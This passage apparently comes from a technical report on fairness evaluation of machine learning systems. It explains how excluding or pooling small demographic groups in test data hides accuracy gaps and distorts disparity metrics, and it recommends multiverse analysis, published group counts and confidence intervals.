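Children were mostly scarce in these data rather than deliberately removed. Erdman and colleagues reviewed 180 public imaging datasets. In the 117 with enough information on age, 4,558 of 489,743 patients were children, or 0.9%, although children account for about 4% of scans in a group of US health systems. A few sources exclude children by design, including UK Biobank, a large British health research database. Sixteen datasets reused images from earlier ones, and the compilers of eight of them discarded the patient ages recorded in their sources, which made the shortage of children harder to see.

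The same scarcity affects testing. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI medical devices labeled for use in children in 2024. Manufacturers had included children in the validation data for 28 and had used only adults for 22. No information was available for the other 99. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, a review from June 2026, describes a general benchmark of 200 chest X-ray cases on which Google's MedGemma model scored 84% and the best of three trainee radiologists scored 77%. The review warns that such performance claims are not reliable for children because major public datasets contain too few of them.

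The best-known case is an older study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Darker-skinned women were scarce in the existing benchmarks, though nobody had removed them. They made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark (22 of 500), and 7.4% in Adience, another benchmark. The researchers built a new benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in it.

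| Service | Overall accuracy | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Error rate, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

If a service had misclassified a third of the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A, its overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 1.5 points. Including so few of these women would therefore have hidden the errors almost as well as including none, but an evaluator could still have found the errors by calculating a separate rate for the group.

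Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they used only the South African photographs, which were of consistent quality. All of Microsoft's errors on those photographs were on darker-skinned women. This suggests that lower image quality in the African parliaments' photographs doesn't explain the pattern. The cause is less certain because the companies did not disclose their training data, so the study can't show whether darker-skinned women were scarce in training as well.

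Soon after the original study measured the problem, all three companies released new versions. By August 2018, their error rates for darker-skinned women on the same photographs had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The companies had not had access to the benchmark, so they could not have tuned their systems to those faces. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study did not test, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group that August.

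Testing by group has since become routine in face recognition, which matches a face to an identity rather than guessing gender. *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarizes how error rates vary by age, sex and race, in a table last updated in March 2025. Better measurement has not prevented harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken matches as of March 2026.

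A speech recognition test that includes one minority group can still miss gaps that affect others. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four commercial systems on recordings of English speakers from the Pacific Northwest and measured the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words spoken. IBM's system had a rate of 21% for both Caucasian American and African American speakers, so testing only those two groups would have shown no gap. The rate was 23% for speakers from the Yakama Nation and 35% for ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers.

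## Calculating the effect on reported accuracy and disparity

Excluding a small group from the test data usually changes reported accuracy very little, but it can make a large reported disparity almost disappear. An evaluator can calculate both effects exactly from a few counts.

### The change in overall accuracy

Let *A* be the model's accuracy on everyone in the test data (a number, not the group called A in the earlier example). Let *p* be the excluded group's share of the test records, *a* the model's accuracy on that group, and *R* its accuracy on everyone else. Overall accuracy is an average in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

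$$A = pa + (1-p)R$$

After the exclusion, the evaluator reports *R* instead of *A*. Solving for *R* and subtracting *A* gives the change:

$$R - A = \frac{A - pa}{1-p} - A = \frac{p(A-a)}{1-p}$$

The term *A* − *a* is how far the model's accuracy on the group falls short of its overall accuracy. Reported accuracy rises if the model does worse on the group than overall, and falls if it does better. Multiplying by *p* makes the change small when the group is small. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of records that remain, makes it slightly larger, because the new average covers fewer people.

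In the earlier example (7,000 people in group A, 2,800 in B and 200 in C), the model that never trained on C is 92%, 90% and 60% accurate for the three groups, and 90.8% accurate overall. Group C's share is 0.02 and its shortfall is 0.908 − 0.60 = 0.308, so excluding C from the test data raises reported accuracy by 0.02 × 0.308 / 0.98, or about 0.006, from 90.8% to 91.4%. The largest accuracy gap between groups falls from 32 points to 2.

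The next table applies the formula to exclusions of different sizes, assuming that the model is 30 percentage points less accurate for the excluded people than overall.

| People excluded | Share of the data | Rise in reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The health agency's two smallest groups | 0.33% | 0.1 points |
| Group C in the example | 2% | 0.6 points |
| Everyone except Black and white people in the filtered COMPAS data | 14.5% | 5.1 points |
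| All but the two largest racial groups in the insurance data of Simson and colleagues | 27.45% | 11.4 points |

The formula also works for other rates if *p* is the group's share of the people included in the rate's denominator. For the true positive rate, *p* is the group's share of actual positives, which can differ greatly from its share of all records.

### Why overall accuracy is a poor alarm

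With everyone included, the model is wrong about 920 of the 10,000 people: 560 in group A, 280 in B and 80 in C. With C excluded, it is wrong about 840 of 9,800. The report then omits the 80 errors in C, and the only visible effect on accuracy is a small increase, from 90.8% to 91.4%.

A reader would have little reason to question a rise of 0.6 points, because accuracy could differ by about that much between two random samples of 10,000 people, even with the same model and groups. The rise also can't exceed the excluded group's share of the data. Even if the model were wrong about all 99 people the health agency left out, excluding them would raise reported accuracy by at most a third of a point.

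Giving each group equal weight makes the problem easier to see. In the example, the plain average of the three group accuracies is 80.7%, and leaving out C raises it to 91%, a change of about 10 points instead of 0.6. However, an evaluator can see this change only by calculating C's accuracy.

Performance measures can also stay fairly stable while fairness results change completely. In their bank marketing experiment, Simson and colleagues prepared the same data in seven ways that other researchers had used, which differed in the version of the dataset, the protected attribute and how people were grouped. They trained 13 models on each preparation and ranked them twice, once by F1 score (a performance measure that combines the true positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct) and once by equalized odds difference. They then compared the rankings across preparations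 using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.75 for performance and 0.04 for fairness. The second-best model for fairness under one preparation was the second-worst under another. The experiment does not isolate the effect of excluding groups, but it shows that a performance score may reveal little about changes in which groups are compared.

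### Why the largest gap cannot rise

The reported gap is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups. In the example, the differences are 2 points between A and B, 32 between A and C, and 30 between B and C. Excluding C removes the last two, so the reported gap falls from 32 points to 2. Excluding a group removes pairs without adding any or changing the differences between the remaining groups. It can therefore lower the reported gap or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

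The gap between the highest and lowest group rates falls only if the excluded group alone had the highest or lowest rate. Excluding a group in the middle doesn't change the gap. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example of how much this kind of measure ignores. Three groups with true positive rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 have a largest gap of 0.7, and so do three groups with rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. If an evaluator excludes the group at 0.8, the gap falls to 0.1 in the first case but only to 0.5 in the second.

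A gap calculated after an exclusion is therefore a lower bound on the gap among all groups. If a report leaves out two of nine groups and shows a gap of 15 points among the other seven, the gap among all nine is at least 15 points. A reader can rely on a bad result despite the missing groups, but a good result might get worse if they were included.

The same reasoning applies to the lowest impact ratio, which is the lowest selection rate divided by the highest. Excluding a group can't reduce the lowest rate or increase the highest, so the ratio can only rise or stay the same. In DCWP's hiring example, the lowest ratio by race is 0.84, for Black applicants compared with white applicants. If white applicants were excluded, the highest rate would be the 50% for Hispanic or Latino applicants, and the ratio for Black applicants would rise to 0.87 even though the tool had selected the same Black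 applicants.

Excluding a group can't make the disparity look worse by either measure, but it may change a ratio much more than a difference. Suppose three groups have false positive rates of 1%, 4% and 20%. The difference between the highest and lowest is 19 points, and the lowest divided by the highest is 0.05. Excluding the group at 1% reduces the difference only to 16 points but quadruples the ratio to 0.20. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) analyzed both approaches and recommend ratios unless there is a specific reason to prefer differences in a given application. Evaluators who follow that advice should take particular care not to leave out a group with a very low rate.

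### The same result for equalized odds difference

Excluding a group can't increase the gap in true positive rate or the gap in false positive rate, so it can't increase the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the two gaps. It also can't increase their average, which Fairlearn can compute instead.

Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* includes an example with 18 records in three groups, a, b and c. Their true positive rates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and their false positive rates are 1.00, 0 and 0.67. The table below shows the result of excluding each group in turn.

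| Group excluded | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| c | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Excluding group c halves the gap in true positive rate, but the final score stays at 1.00 because the other gap is larger. A reader who sees only the final score can't detect that change, which is a good reason to publish both gaps. (Group b has just one actual negative, so its false positive rate could only be 0 or 1.)

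A group can also look well served on one rate and badly served on the other. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a model that detects enlarged hearts, tested on subgroups that an algorithm found in the data. One subgroup had the highest true positive rate, 98%, but its false positive rate was also 98%, so the model was labeling almost everyone in it as having the condition. Someone who looked only at true positive rates might think that excluding these patients left out a group the model served well.

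### When an exclusion can make disparity look worse

The proof requires that every remaining group keeps the same rate and that the measure uses only the highest and lowest rates. If either condition fails, excluding a group can increase the reported disparity.

Pooling breaks the first condition. In the example, pooling B and C produces a group of 3,000 people, and the model is correct for 2,640 of them, or 88%. The accuracy gap with group A is then 4 percentage points. This is slightly more informative than the 2-point gap after excluding C, but both are far below the true gap of 32 points.

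Pooling groups can also hide more of the disparity than excluding one does. Suppose group A has 8,000 people and an accuracy of 92%, and two other groups have 1,000 people each and accuracies of 85% and 99%. Pooling the two smaller groups gives them a combined accuracy of 92%, the same as group A, so the reported gap is zero. Excluding the group at 99% instead leaves a gap of 7 points between the other two.

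| Treatment | Groups at 92%, 90% and 60%: accuracy | Largest gap | Groups at 92%, 85% and 99%: accuracy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group separate | 90.8% | 32 points | 92.0% | 14 points |
| Two smaller groups pooled | 90.8% | 4 points | 92.0% | 0 points |
| Last group excluded | 91.4% | 2 points | 91.2% | 7 points |

Pooling can't increase the largest gap either, compared with keeping every group separate, because a merged category's rate always lies between the rates of the groups inside it. But if an evaluator pools groups and then drops one from the merged category, that category's rate changes. In the second case, the reported gap would rise from 0 to 7 points.

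Merging groups whose results differ in opposite directions is a realistic risk. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) cites a 2023 study of clinical risk models in which performance often varied more within four commonly used ethnic categories than between them. In the health insurance study, one of the evaluation options Simson and colleagues used compared the white majority with everyone else. They found that this grouping could consistently hide unequal treatment of minority groups.

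In the second case in the table, the model does better on the excluded group than overall, so the exclusion lowers reported accuracy from 92.0% to 91.2%. It also makes the model look fairer, because the largest gap falls from 14 points to 7. An evaluator checking for exclusions therefore can't assume that they always raise reported accuracy.

Fairlearn's option of comparing each group with the overall rate breaks the first condition in another way, because the overall rate changes when a group is left out. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% for a group of 8,000 people, 70% for a group of 1,000 and 60% for another group of 1,000. Overall accuracy is 85%, and the largest distance from it is 25 points, for the group at 60%. Excluding the group at 70% raises overall accuracy to 86.7%, so the largest distance grows to 26.7 points. Another weakness of this method, which *Towards Intersectionality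 in Machine Learning* points out, is that the majority has the most influence on the overall rate, so minority groups will usually be furthest from it.

Cut-offs calculated from the test data, such as the median score in New York's hiring audits, cause a similar problem. For example, if three groups of 100 applicants have 60, 30 and 60 people above the median, the lowest impact ratio is 0.50. If an auditor deletes the third group and recalculates the median, the median falls, because most of the deleted group scored above it. Of the remaining 200 applicants, 100 are now above the median, ten more than before. If those ten all belong to the first group, the shares are 70% and 30%, and the ratio drops to 0.43. DCWP prevents this by requiring auditors to use the median of the full sample. The same problem can occur when a model labels a fixed percentage of people positive and the evaluator resets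 the threshold after removing a group.

Excluding a racial group can also change a comparison by sex. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for both 5,000 men and 5,000 women. The evaluator excludes a racial group of 150 men and 50 women for whom it is 60% accurate. Accuracy for the remaining people is 90.9% for men and 90.3% for women, so the exclusion creates a small gap by sex. The proof covers comparisons between whole groups when the evaluator excludes one of them, but not filters that remove some members of several groups, such as testing only on citizens.

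Measures that average over all the groups do not meet the second condition. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, list several that researchers and software libraries use, including the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the groups' rates from their mean. With rates of 92%, 85% and 99%, the mean is 92% and the distances are 0, 7 and 7 points, for an average of 4.7. Excluding the group at 92% leaves the mean unchanged but raises the average distance to 7, because that group was the closest to the mean. The variance, calculated as the sum of the squared distances divided by one less than the number of groups, doubles from 49 to 98.

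### Recovering the missing result

Readers can sometimes calculate an excluded group's accuracy by subtraction. Suppose a report gives accuracy for groups A and B and leaves out C, but its overall accuracy of 90.8% covers all 10,000 people. The model was right about 9,080 people overall, including 6,440 in A and 2,520 in B. That leaves 120 correct predictions for the 200 people in C, an accuracy of 60%.

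Rounding makes this method less precise. If 90.8% is a rounded figure, C's accuracy could be from about 57% to 63%. If the report rounds overall accuracy to 91%, the range is 45% to 95%, even with exact figures for A and B. An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing the number of correct predictions, not just percentages. If more than one group is missing, subtraction gives only their combined accuracy.

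It does not work if the evaluator deleted C before calculating overall accuracy. Suppose the report says only that it excluded 200 people and that accuracy for the other 9,800 was 91.4%. Overall accuracy for all 10,000 must lie between 89.6% (if the model was wrong about everyone in C) and 91.6% (if it was right about everyone in C). But the largest gap between groups could be anything from 2 to 92 points. A reader who knows how many people were excluded can therefore estimate overall accuracy fairly well, but needs the excluded group's own rates to estimate the disparity.

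The table assumes that the evaluator removes one whole group and that the report gives the results and group sizes for everyone else.

| Metric | What excluding a group can do | What a reader needs to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Raise or lower it | The group's size and number of correct predictions |
| Lowest accuracy of any group | Raise it or leave it unchanged | The group's accuracy |
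| Largest gap between any two groups | Lower it or leave it unchanged | The group's rate |
| Lowest impact ratio, from selections | Raise it or leave it unchanged | The group's selection rate |
| Lowest impact ratio, from scores with a recalculated median | Raise or lower it | Each group's share above the full sample's median |
| Equalized odds difference, largest or average gap | Lower it or leave it unchanged | The group's true and false positive rates |
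| Largest distance from the overall rate | Raise or lower it | The group's rate and the number of people it covers |
| Mean absolute deviation or variance across groups | Raise or lower it | The group's rate |
| Gap between the majority and a pooled minority | Raise or lower it | The group's rate and the number of people it covers |

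## Checking how far a fairness score depends on who is counted

The calculations so far change one choice at a time, but an evaluator usually makes several choices about who counts. They may pool small groups or keep them separate, exclude some groups or none, and test on everyone or only on people in one county. These choices interact, so excluding a tiny group can halve a disparity score if the evaluator scores each group separately, but have no effect if they have already pooled that group with others.

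Multiverse analysis shows these effects together. The evaluator repeats the calculation under every combination of the defensible choices and reports all the results. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016, after researchers had failed to reproduce many findings in the field. Simson gives the example of a study in which 61 analysts used the same data to find out whether soccer players with dark skin are more likely to get a red card than players with light skin. Their answers ranged from slightly lower odds for players with dark skin (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). Someone who read only one of those analyses would not have known how much the answer depended on the analyst.

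### Running the analysis on a finished model

The analysis needs one finished model and one set of test records. It has six steps:

1. Run the model once on all the test records. Save each person's prediction, true outcome, race, county and any other trait that might decide whether they count.
2. List the choices and the options for each one.
3. Drop combinations that make no sense, such as pooling minority groups when only one is left.
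4. Before calculating any scores, choose a main evaluation. It should normally cover everyone the system will serve and give each group its own result.
5. Calculate the score for every remaining combination, and record how many people are in each group.
6. Publish the main score, followed by all the others.

The evaluator doesn't retrain the model, so even thousands of combinations take little computing. Simson and colleagues recommend this version of the method as a low-compute way to protect against misleading scores. To find the number of combinations, the evaluator multiplies the number of options for each decision. Two ways of grouping people, two decisions about exclusion and seven test populations make 28 evaluations, and adding three versions of the equalized odds difference would make 84.

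The earlier example with groups A, B and C is a very small multiverse. A good report would present the 32-point gap between the separate groups as the main result, then note that pooling B and C reduces the gap to 4 points and leaving out C reduces it to 2.

The evaluator should never publish only the lowest (best) of the 28 scores, because it can look good even when the model has serious gaps. The average is also a poor summary, because it depends on how many options of each kind the evaluator happened to list. Every evaluation draws on the same test records, so the range of scores doesn't show how much they would change with a different sample of people, as a margin of error would.

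Deciding which options are defensible takes judgment, and a precise question helps. Simson notes that an analyst could consider a nearly unlimited number of choices, and that only plausible combinations belong in the analysis. Other researchers later reanalyzed the red-card data and argued that answers vary less when the question is more exact. Suppose the health agency asks whether its model works equally well for all nine racial groups among the residents it serves. Neither a test limited to one county nor a comparison of white residents with everyone else answers that question. The agency can still calculate those scores, but it should label them as answers to different questions.

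### One model, 28 scores

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) applied 28 evaluations to each of the 61,440 models they had built to study design decisions such as training exclusion. The models used US census survey data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 a year to predict whether a person had public health insurance, such as Medicare or Medicaid. The protected attribute was race, with nine categories, and the fairness score was the equalized odds difference.

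The researchers varied three things. They either compared all nine groups separately or compared white people with a single pooled minority group. They either kept every group in the test data or removed the groups that the developer had dropped from training. They tested on seven populations: everyone, the largest region, the region with the largest share of white residents, Los Angeles County, San Francisco County, people without military service, and US citizens.

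This produced 1,720,320 scores without changing the models or their predictions. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. For 5.80%, or about 3,560 models, the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

The researchers looked closely at one model whose scores varied by the median amount. Its developer had dropped the two smallest racial groups, about 0.33% of the records, from the training data. The scores in the table below come from a chart in the paper. They are matched to populations in the order the paper lists them, which puts 0.638, the known score for everyone, in the correct row.

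| People tested | Nine groups separate | Two smallest groups excluded, others separate | White people compared with a pooled minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Largest region | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Region with the largest white share | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles County | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| San Francisco County | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| People without military service | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
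| US citizens | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The last column covers two sets of evaluations, because the pooled scores are the same to two decimal places with and without the two smallest groups. There are 28 scores in all. Simson and colleagues give the model's lowest score as 0, although the lowest value in their chart is 0.02. Either way, the same predictions look very unfair in one evaluation and almost perfectly fair in another.

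An evaluator could report this model as follows: "The equalized odds difference is 0.64 with all nine racial groups compared separately, 0.33 without the two smallest groups, and 0.02 if all minority groups are merged. The full table gives the results for other populations." Readers would then know that the more favorable scores depend on leaving groups out or merging them.

### How much of the spread comes from test exclusion

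The headline figure of 94.51% combines the effects of pooling, test exclusion and the choice of population. Simson and colleagues calculated how much each design decision contributed to the variation in scores, but not how much each of the three evaluation choices did. One chart shows the distribution of scores with and without test exclusion, but it has no printed numbers. The published figures allow a partial answer, and another researcher could calculate test exclusion's share from the full set of scores, which Simson and colleagues have made public.

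For the model in the table, 14 pairs of evaluations differ only in whether the two smallest groups are excluded from the test data. Excluding them lowers the score in three pairs (by 0.31 for everyone, 0.29 for people without military service and 0.24 for citizens) and leaves it unchanged in the other 11, for an average fall of 0.06. Another 14 pairs differ only in whether groups are pooled. Pooling lowers the score in every pair, by an average of 0.55, a much larger effect than exclusion. But in the evaluation that should count most, with everyone tested and every group separate, excluding about one person in 300 halves the score.

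Excluding the two groups had no effect in any of the four local tests. Either the local data contained nobody from those groups, or other groups had the highest and lowest rates.

The number of people excluded poorly predicts how much the score changes. The researchers also examined a model whose scores varied more than usual. Its developer had dropped the category "Some Other Race alone", about 16% of the records. When everyone was tested and the groups were kept separate, this model scored 1.00 whether or not the test data included that category, so the largest gap must have been between other groups.

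In Los Angeles County, one of this model's scores rises from 0.10 to 0.12 when the category is excluded, which can't happen if the remaining groups keep the same rates. The model labels a fixed percentage of people, so recalculating the cut-off after the exclusion could explain the rise, but Simson and colleagues state that none of the 28 evaluations changes a model's predictions.

A second calculation shows that scores can vary widely without any test exclusion. The study removed from testing only groups that the developer had removed from training. A fifth of the models (12,288) had trained on every group, so none of their tests left a group out. Across the whole study, about 3,370 models had a range below 0.9. Even if all of those were among the 12,288, the remaining 8,900 or so (73%) would still have a range of at least 0.9 from pooling and the choice of population alone.

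The range also depends on which options the researchers included. They based the options on common practice, including practices they discourage. The 94.51% figure therefore describes how far scores can move under practices people use, and careful evaluators should see less variation. With all nine groups kept separate, the model in the table would score 0.64 when tested on everyone, 0.64 on people without military service and 0.65 on citizens.

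### Why a score of 1 may be due to chance

A very small group can have a rate of 0 or 1 by chance, and two such groups can produce the largest possible score. Suppose a model finds 70% of actual positives in every group, so there is no true gap, but two of the groups have only one actual positive each in the test data. Each of these two groups has a measured true positive rate of 1 if the model finds that person and 0 if it misses them. The chance that the model finds one and misses the other, which makes the score 1, is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

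With more groups of this kind, a false alarm becomes more likely. If *k* groups have one actual positive each and the model finds a share *t* of positives in every group, the chance of at least one rate of 0 and one rate of 1 is

$$1 - t^k - (1-t)^k$$

With *t* = 0.7, this chance is 63% for three groups and 83% for five. False positive rates can produce a score of 1 in the same way, so the real chance is higher.

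This probably explains some of the high scores in the study. A test limited to one county has fewer people in every racial group, and the table shows scores of 1.00 for San Francisco County and for the region with the largest white share. Pooling small groups has the opposite effect, because the merged category is large enough to have a stable rate. A multiverse that contains both tiny local groups and pooled groups will often produce scores near both ends of the scale, so a range of 0.9 doesn't mean the model's true disparity is large.

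The fall from 0.64 to 0.33 is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may work badly for one of the two smallest groups, or it may have made a few mistakes by chance among very few people. To tell these apart, an evaluator would need the number of people and errors in each group, which is why the fifth step of the procedure records group sizes.

The study also covers only one prediction task, and its models were of moderate quality, with accuracy ranging from 42% to 72%. Simson and colleagues claim only that such decisions can matter and deserve checking, not that the same ones would matter most elsewhere.

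### When the evaluation leads a buyer to the wrong model

Many buyers use fairness scores to choose between models. In this invented example, a county compares two models' true positive rates for three groups.

| Model | Large group | Medium group | Small group | Gap, all groups | Gap without the small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

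If the evaluation leaves out the small group, the county will think Y is the fairer model. With all three groups included, Y's gap is three times as large as X's. The county would have bought a model that misses 45% of actual positives in the small group instead of one that misses 28%.

The bank marketing experiment described earlier found reversals like this in real data. Nine papers had used data on a Portuguese bank's sales calls to predict which clients would open a term deposit, and Simson and colleagues used the seven ways these papers had prepared the data. The papers treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute and split age into two groups in three different ways, so readers might mistake seven different tests for the same one.

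The fairness rankings from different ways of preparing the data were almost unrelated, even though the researchers averaged each model's scores over ten splits into training and test data. A buyer who picked the model with the best fairness score under one preparation had little reason to expect it to rank well under another.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of test exclusion, and it has other limits as a guide to buying a model. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, since a model that treats age groups equally need not treat married and single people equally. The models also scored fairly close together, with the best and worst equalized odds differences only 0.10 apart on average. Small changes could therefore reorder the models, and choosing a lower-ranked one might do little harm.

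Rankings by selection rate were more stable than rankings by equalized odds difference. Simson and colleagues attribute this to sample size, because a selection rate uses everyone in the group, while their version of the equalized odds difference uses only the actual positives. The fairness rankings were again unstable when they repeated the experiment with algorithms designed to be fair.

*Bias Begins with Data* supports the same conclusion with its comparison of bias-reduction methods. Simson and colleagues compared the methods in 136 scenarios, each pairing a dataset with one or more protected attributes. Some methods tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably and none was consistently best. In many cases the methods changed a score by 0.01 or less. The researchers pooled groups in the same way throughout, so the differences between scenarios came from the data and the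 attributes rather than from test exclusion.

A buyer should therefore ask for every candidate model's predictions on the same test records, with the same groups, and compare the models using the main evaluation. The other evaluations show whether the choice depends on which groups are counted. If the ranking reverses when one group is left out, the buyer should look at that group's error rates before deciding.

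### Fairness hacking and carelessness

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) use the title phrase to mean deliberately making an unfair algorithm look fair by choosing what to measure and report. They compare it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Unlike a p-hacker, who usually wants to find an effect, a company accused of discrimination may want to find none.

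Their definition covers choosing which protected attributes to analyze as well as choosing the metric. When they applied 12 metrics to one model trained on US medical survey data, four indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. Simson and colleagues extend the term to evaluation settings, including test exclusion, because these can change a score even if the metric stays the same.

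A low score or a missing group doesn't prove bad intent. Meding and Hagendorff discuss the dispute over COMPAS, in which ProPublica reported that the risk scores were biased against Black defendants and the developer, Northpointe, defended them using a different measure of fairness. They call it arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but say they cannot assert that either side did it intentionally. Carelessness is often the likelier explanation for a missing group. In the COMPAS survey described earlier, 58 of 59 papers discarded or merged racial groups, which looks more like habit than an effort to mislead.

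Records made during the evaluation are better evidence of intent than the score. If the health agency's analyst used a standard template that dropped every group with fewer than 100 people, and never calculated a score for all nine groups, the omission would be careless. If the analyst calculated both scores and reported only the better one, the omission would be harder to justify. The analyst might have honestly believed that the two smallest groups were too small to measure, but that would be a reason to publish both scores with the group sizes.

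Meding and Hagendorff borrow safeguards from research on p-hacking, and these work against both problems. They recommend deciding which attributes to test before looking at the data, justifying the choice of metric, and registering the plan in advance. For test exclusion, the plan should also name the groups and state any minimum group size. An evaluator who later departs from the plan can say so and give both results.

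They also recommend publishing a range of uncertainty with every score, and widening it when an analysis makes many comparisons. In the medical survey data, the gap in true positive rate between racial groups was 12.1 percentage points, with a range of 0.3 to 23.8. After an adjustment for testing 134 attributes, the range ran from 33.4 points in the same direction to 9.3 in the other. The adjusted range includes zero, so the data don't establish a gap, but they don't rule out a very large one.

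A reader can usually judge a report without knowing why the analyst left groups out. They can ask for the main evaluation with every group included, the group sizes, and a list of all the evaluations the analyst ran. An analyst who left groups out through carelessness can usually produce the missing results in an afternoon, because the model already exists and the records only need to go back into the test data. A refusal doesn't prove fairness hacking, but the reader should then treat the published score as covering only the groups it names.

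## Measuring groups with few people in the test data

People who leave small groups out of the test data often worry, with good reason, that an error rate calculated from a handful of people may be mostly chance. Evaluators can address this problem without leaving anyone out, but each method has drawbacks, and for the smallest groups there may still be too little data to draw a conclusion.

### The argument for dropping small groups

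The health agency's smallest group has three people, so the model's accuracy on it can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A model that predicts correctly for 92% of such people in the long run can't score 92% here, and one changed prediction moves the score by 33 points. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the likely scores can also jump when a small group gains one member. Two small groups of slightly different sizes can therefore get different scores from a model that treats them alike.

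Some rates may be undefined for a group. If it has no actual positives, for example, calculating its true positive rate would mean dividing by zero. Briscoe and colleagues counted 20 ways to distribute three people among true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, and 4 of these leave the true positive rate undefined, though accuracy is always defined. The risk of an undefined true positive rate depends on how common positives are. If 5% of people are positive, a group of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none. Software that replaces the undefined rate with 0 would give the group the worst possible score.

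Small groups also inflate the largest measured gap between groups, even when they have far more people than the groups with a single actual positive in the earlier calculation. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate for each of nine groups. With 50 people in each group, the highest and lowest measured accuracies will differ by about 17 points on average, just by chance. With 1,000 people in each, the average difference is about 4 points. Lum and colleagues show that several common disparity measures overstate the true disparity for this reason, especially when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, doesn't solve the problem, because it builds its range around a figure that is already too high.

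An evaluator who drops small groups avoids all three problems, but the report then treats those groups as if they had no gap. Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalize people who are already marginalized. They offer a correction that keeps every group. It uses the variance of the groups' rates, which on average equals the true variance plus the amount that chance adds:

$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average of the groups' squared standard errors}$$

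The evaluator subtracts the last term, which is the variance due to chance. In the example with 50 people per group, chance adds 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which is all of the variance, so the corrected figure is about zero. Bootstrapping adds more chance variation, so the researchers subtract a second term when they use it. On a dataset of US incomes, disparities were statistically significant under the uncorrected measures but not under the corrected one. The correction gives a better summary of all the groups, but an evaluator interested in one small group needs an interval for that group.

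### Publishing intervals and counts

A confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. For accuracy and other simple proportions, the Wilson interval works well even in small samples. If the measured rate is *p̂*, the number of people is *n*, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

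Suppose a model is right about 12 of 20 people. Then *p̂* is 0.6, *z*²/2*n* is 0.096, the square root is 0.120 and the denominator is 1.192. The ends of the interval are (0.696 − 0.235)/1.192 = 0.39 and (0.696 + 0.235)/1.192 = 0.78.

| Correct predictions | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% to 56% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 58 of 96 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
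| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

In the earlier example, the best-served group had an accuracy of 92%. The intervals for 12 of 20 and 120 of 200 both exclude that figure, so either sample would reveal a large gap. Even three people would be enough if the model were wrong about all of them. A small sample can show that a very large gap exists, though it can't measure the gap precisely. The health agency could have estimated accuracy for its other excluded group, which had 96 people, to within about 10 percentage points.

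Intervals take almost no effort to calculate. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents free software that attaches a Wilson interval to every accuracy and true positive rate. The evaluator should print the counts beside the interval unless the counts would identify someone. For a true positive rate, the correct count to use as *n* is the number of actual positives in the group.

The formula assumes that the records are independent and represent the people the system will serve. In the hospital data described earlier, 43 encounters came from 38 patients, so an interval calculated as if they were 43 separate people would probably be too narrow. An interval also can't correct for the selective samples that Pfohl and colleagues studied.

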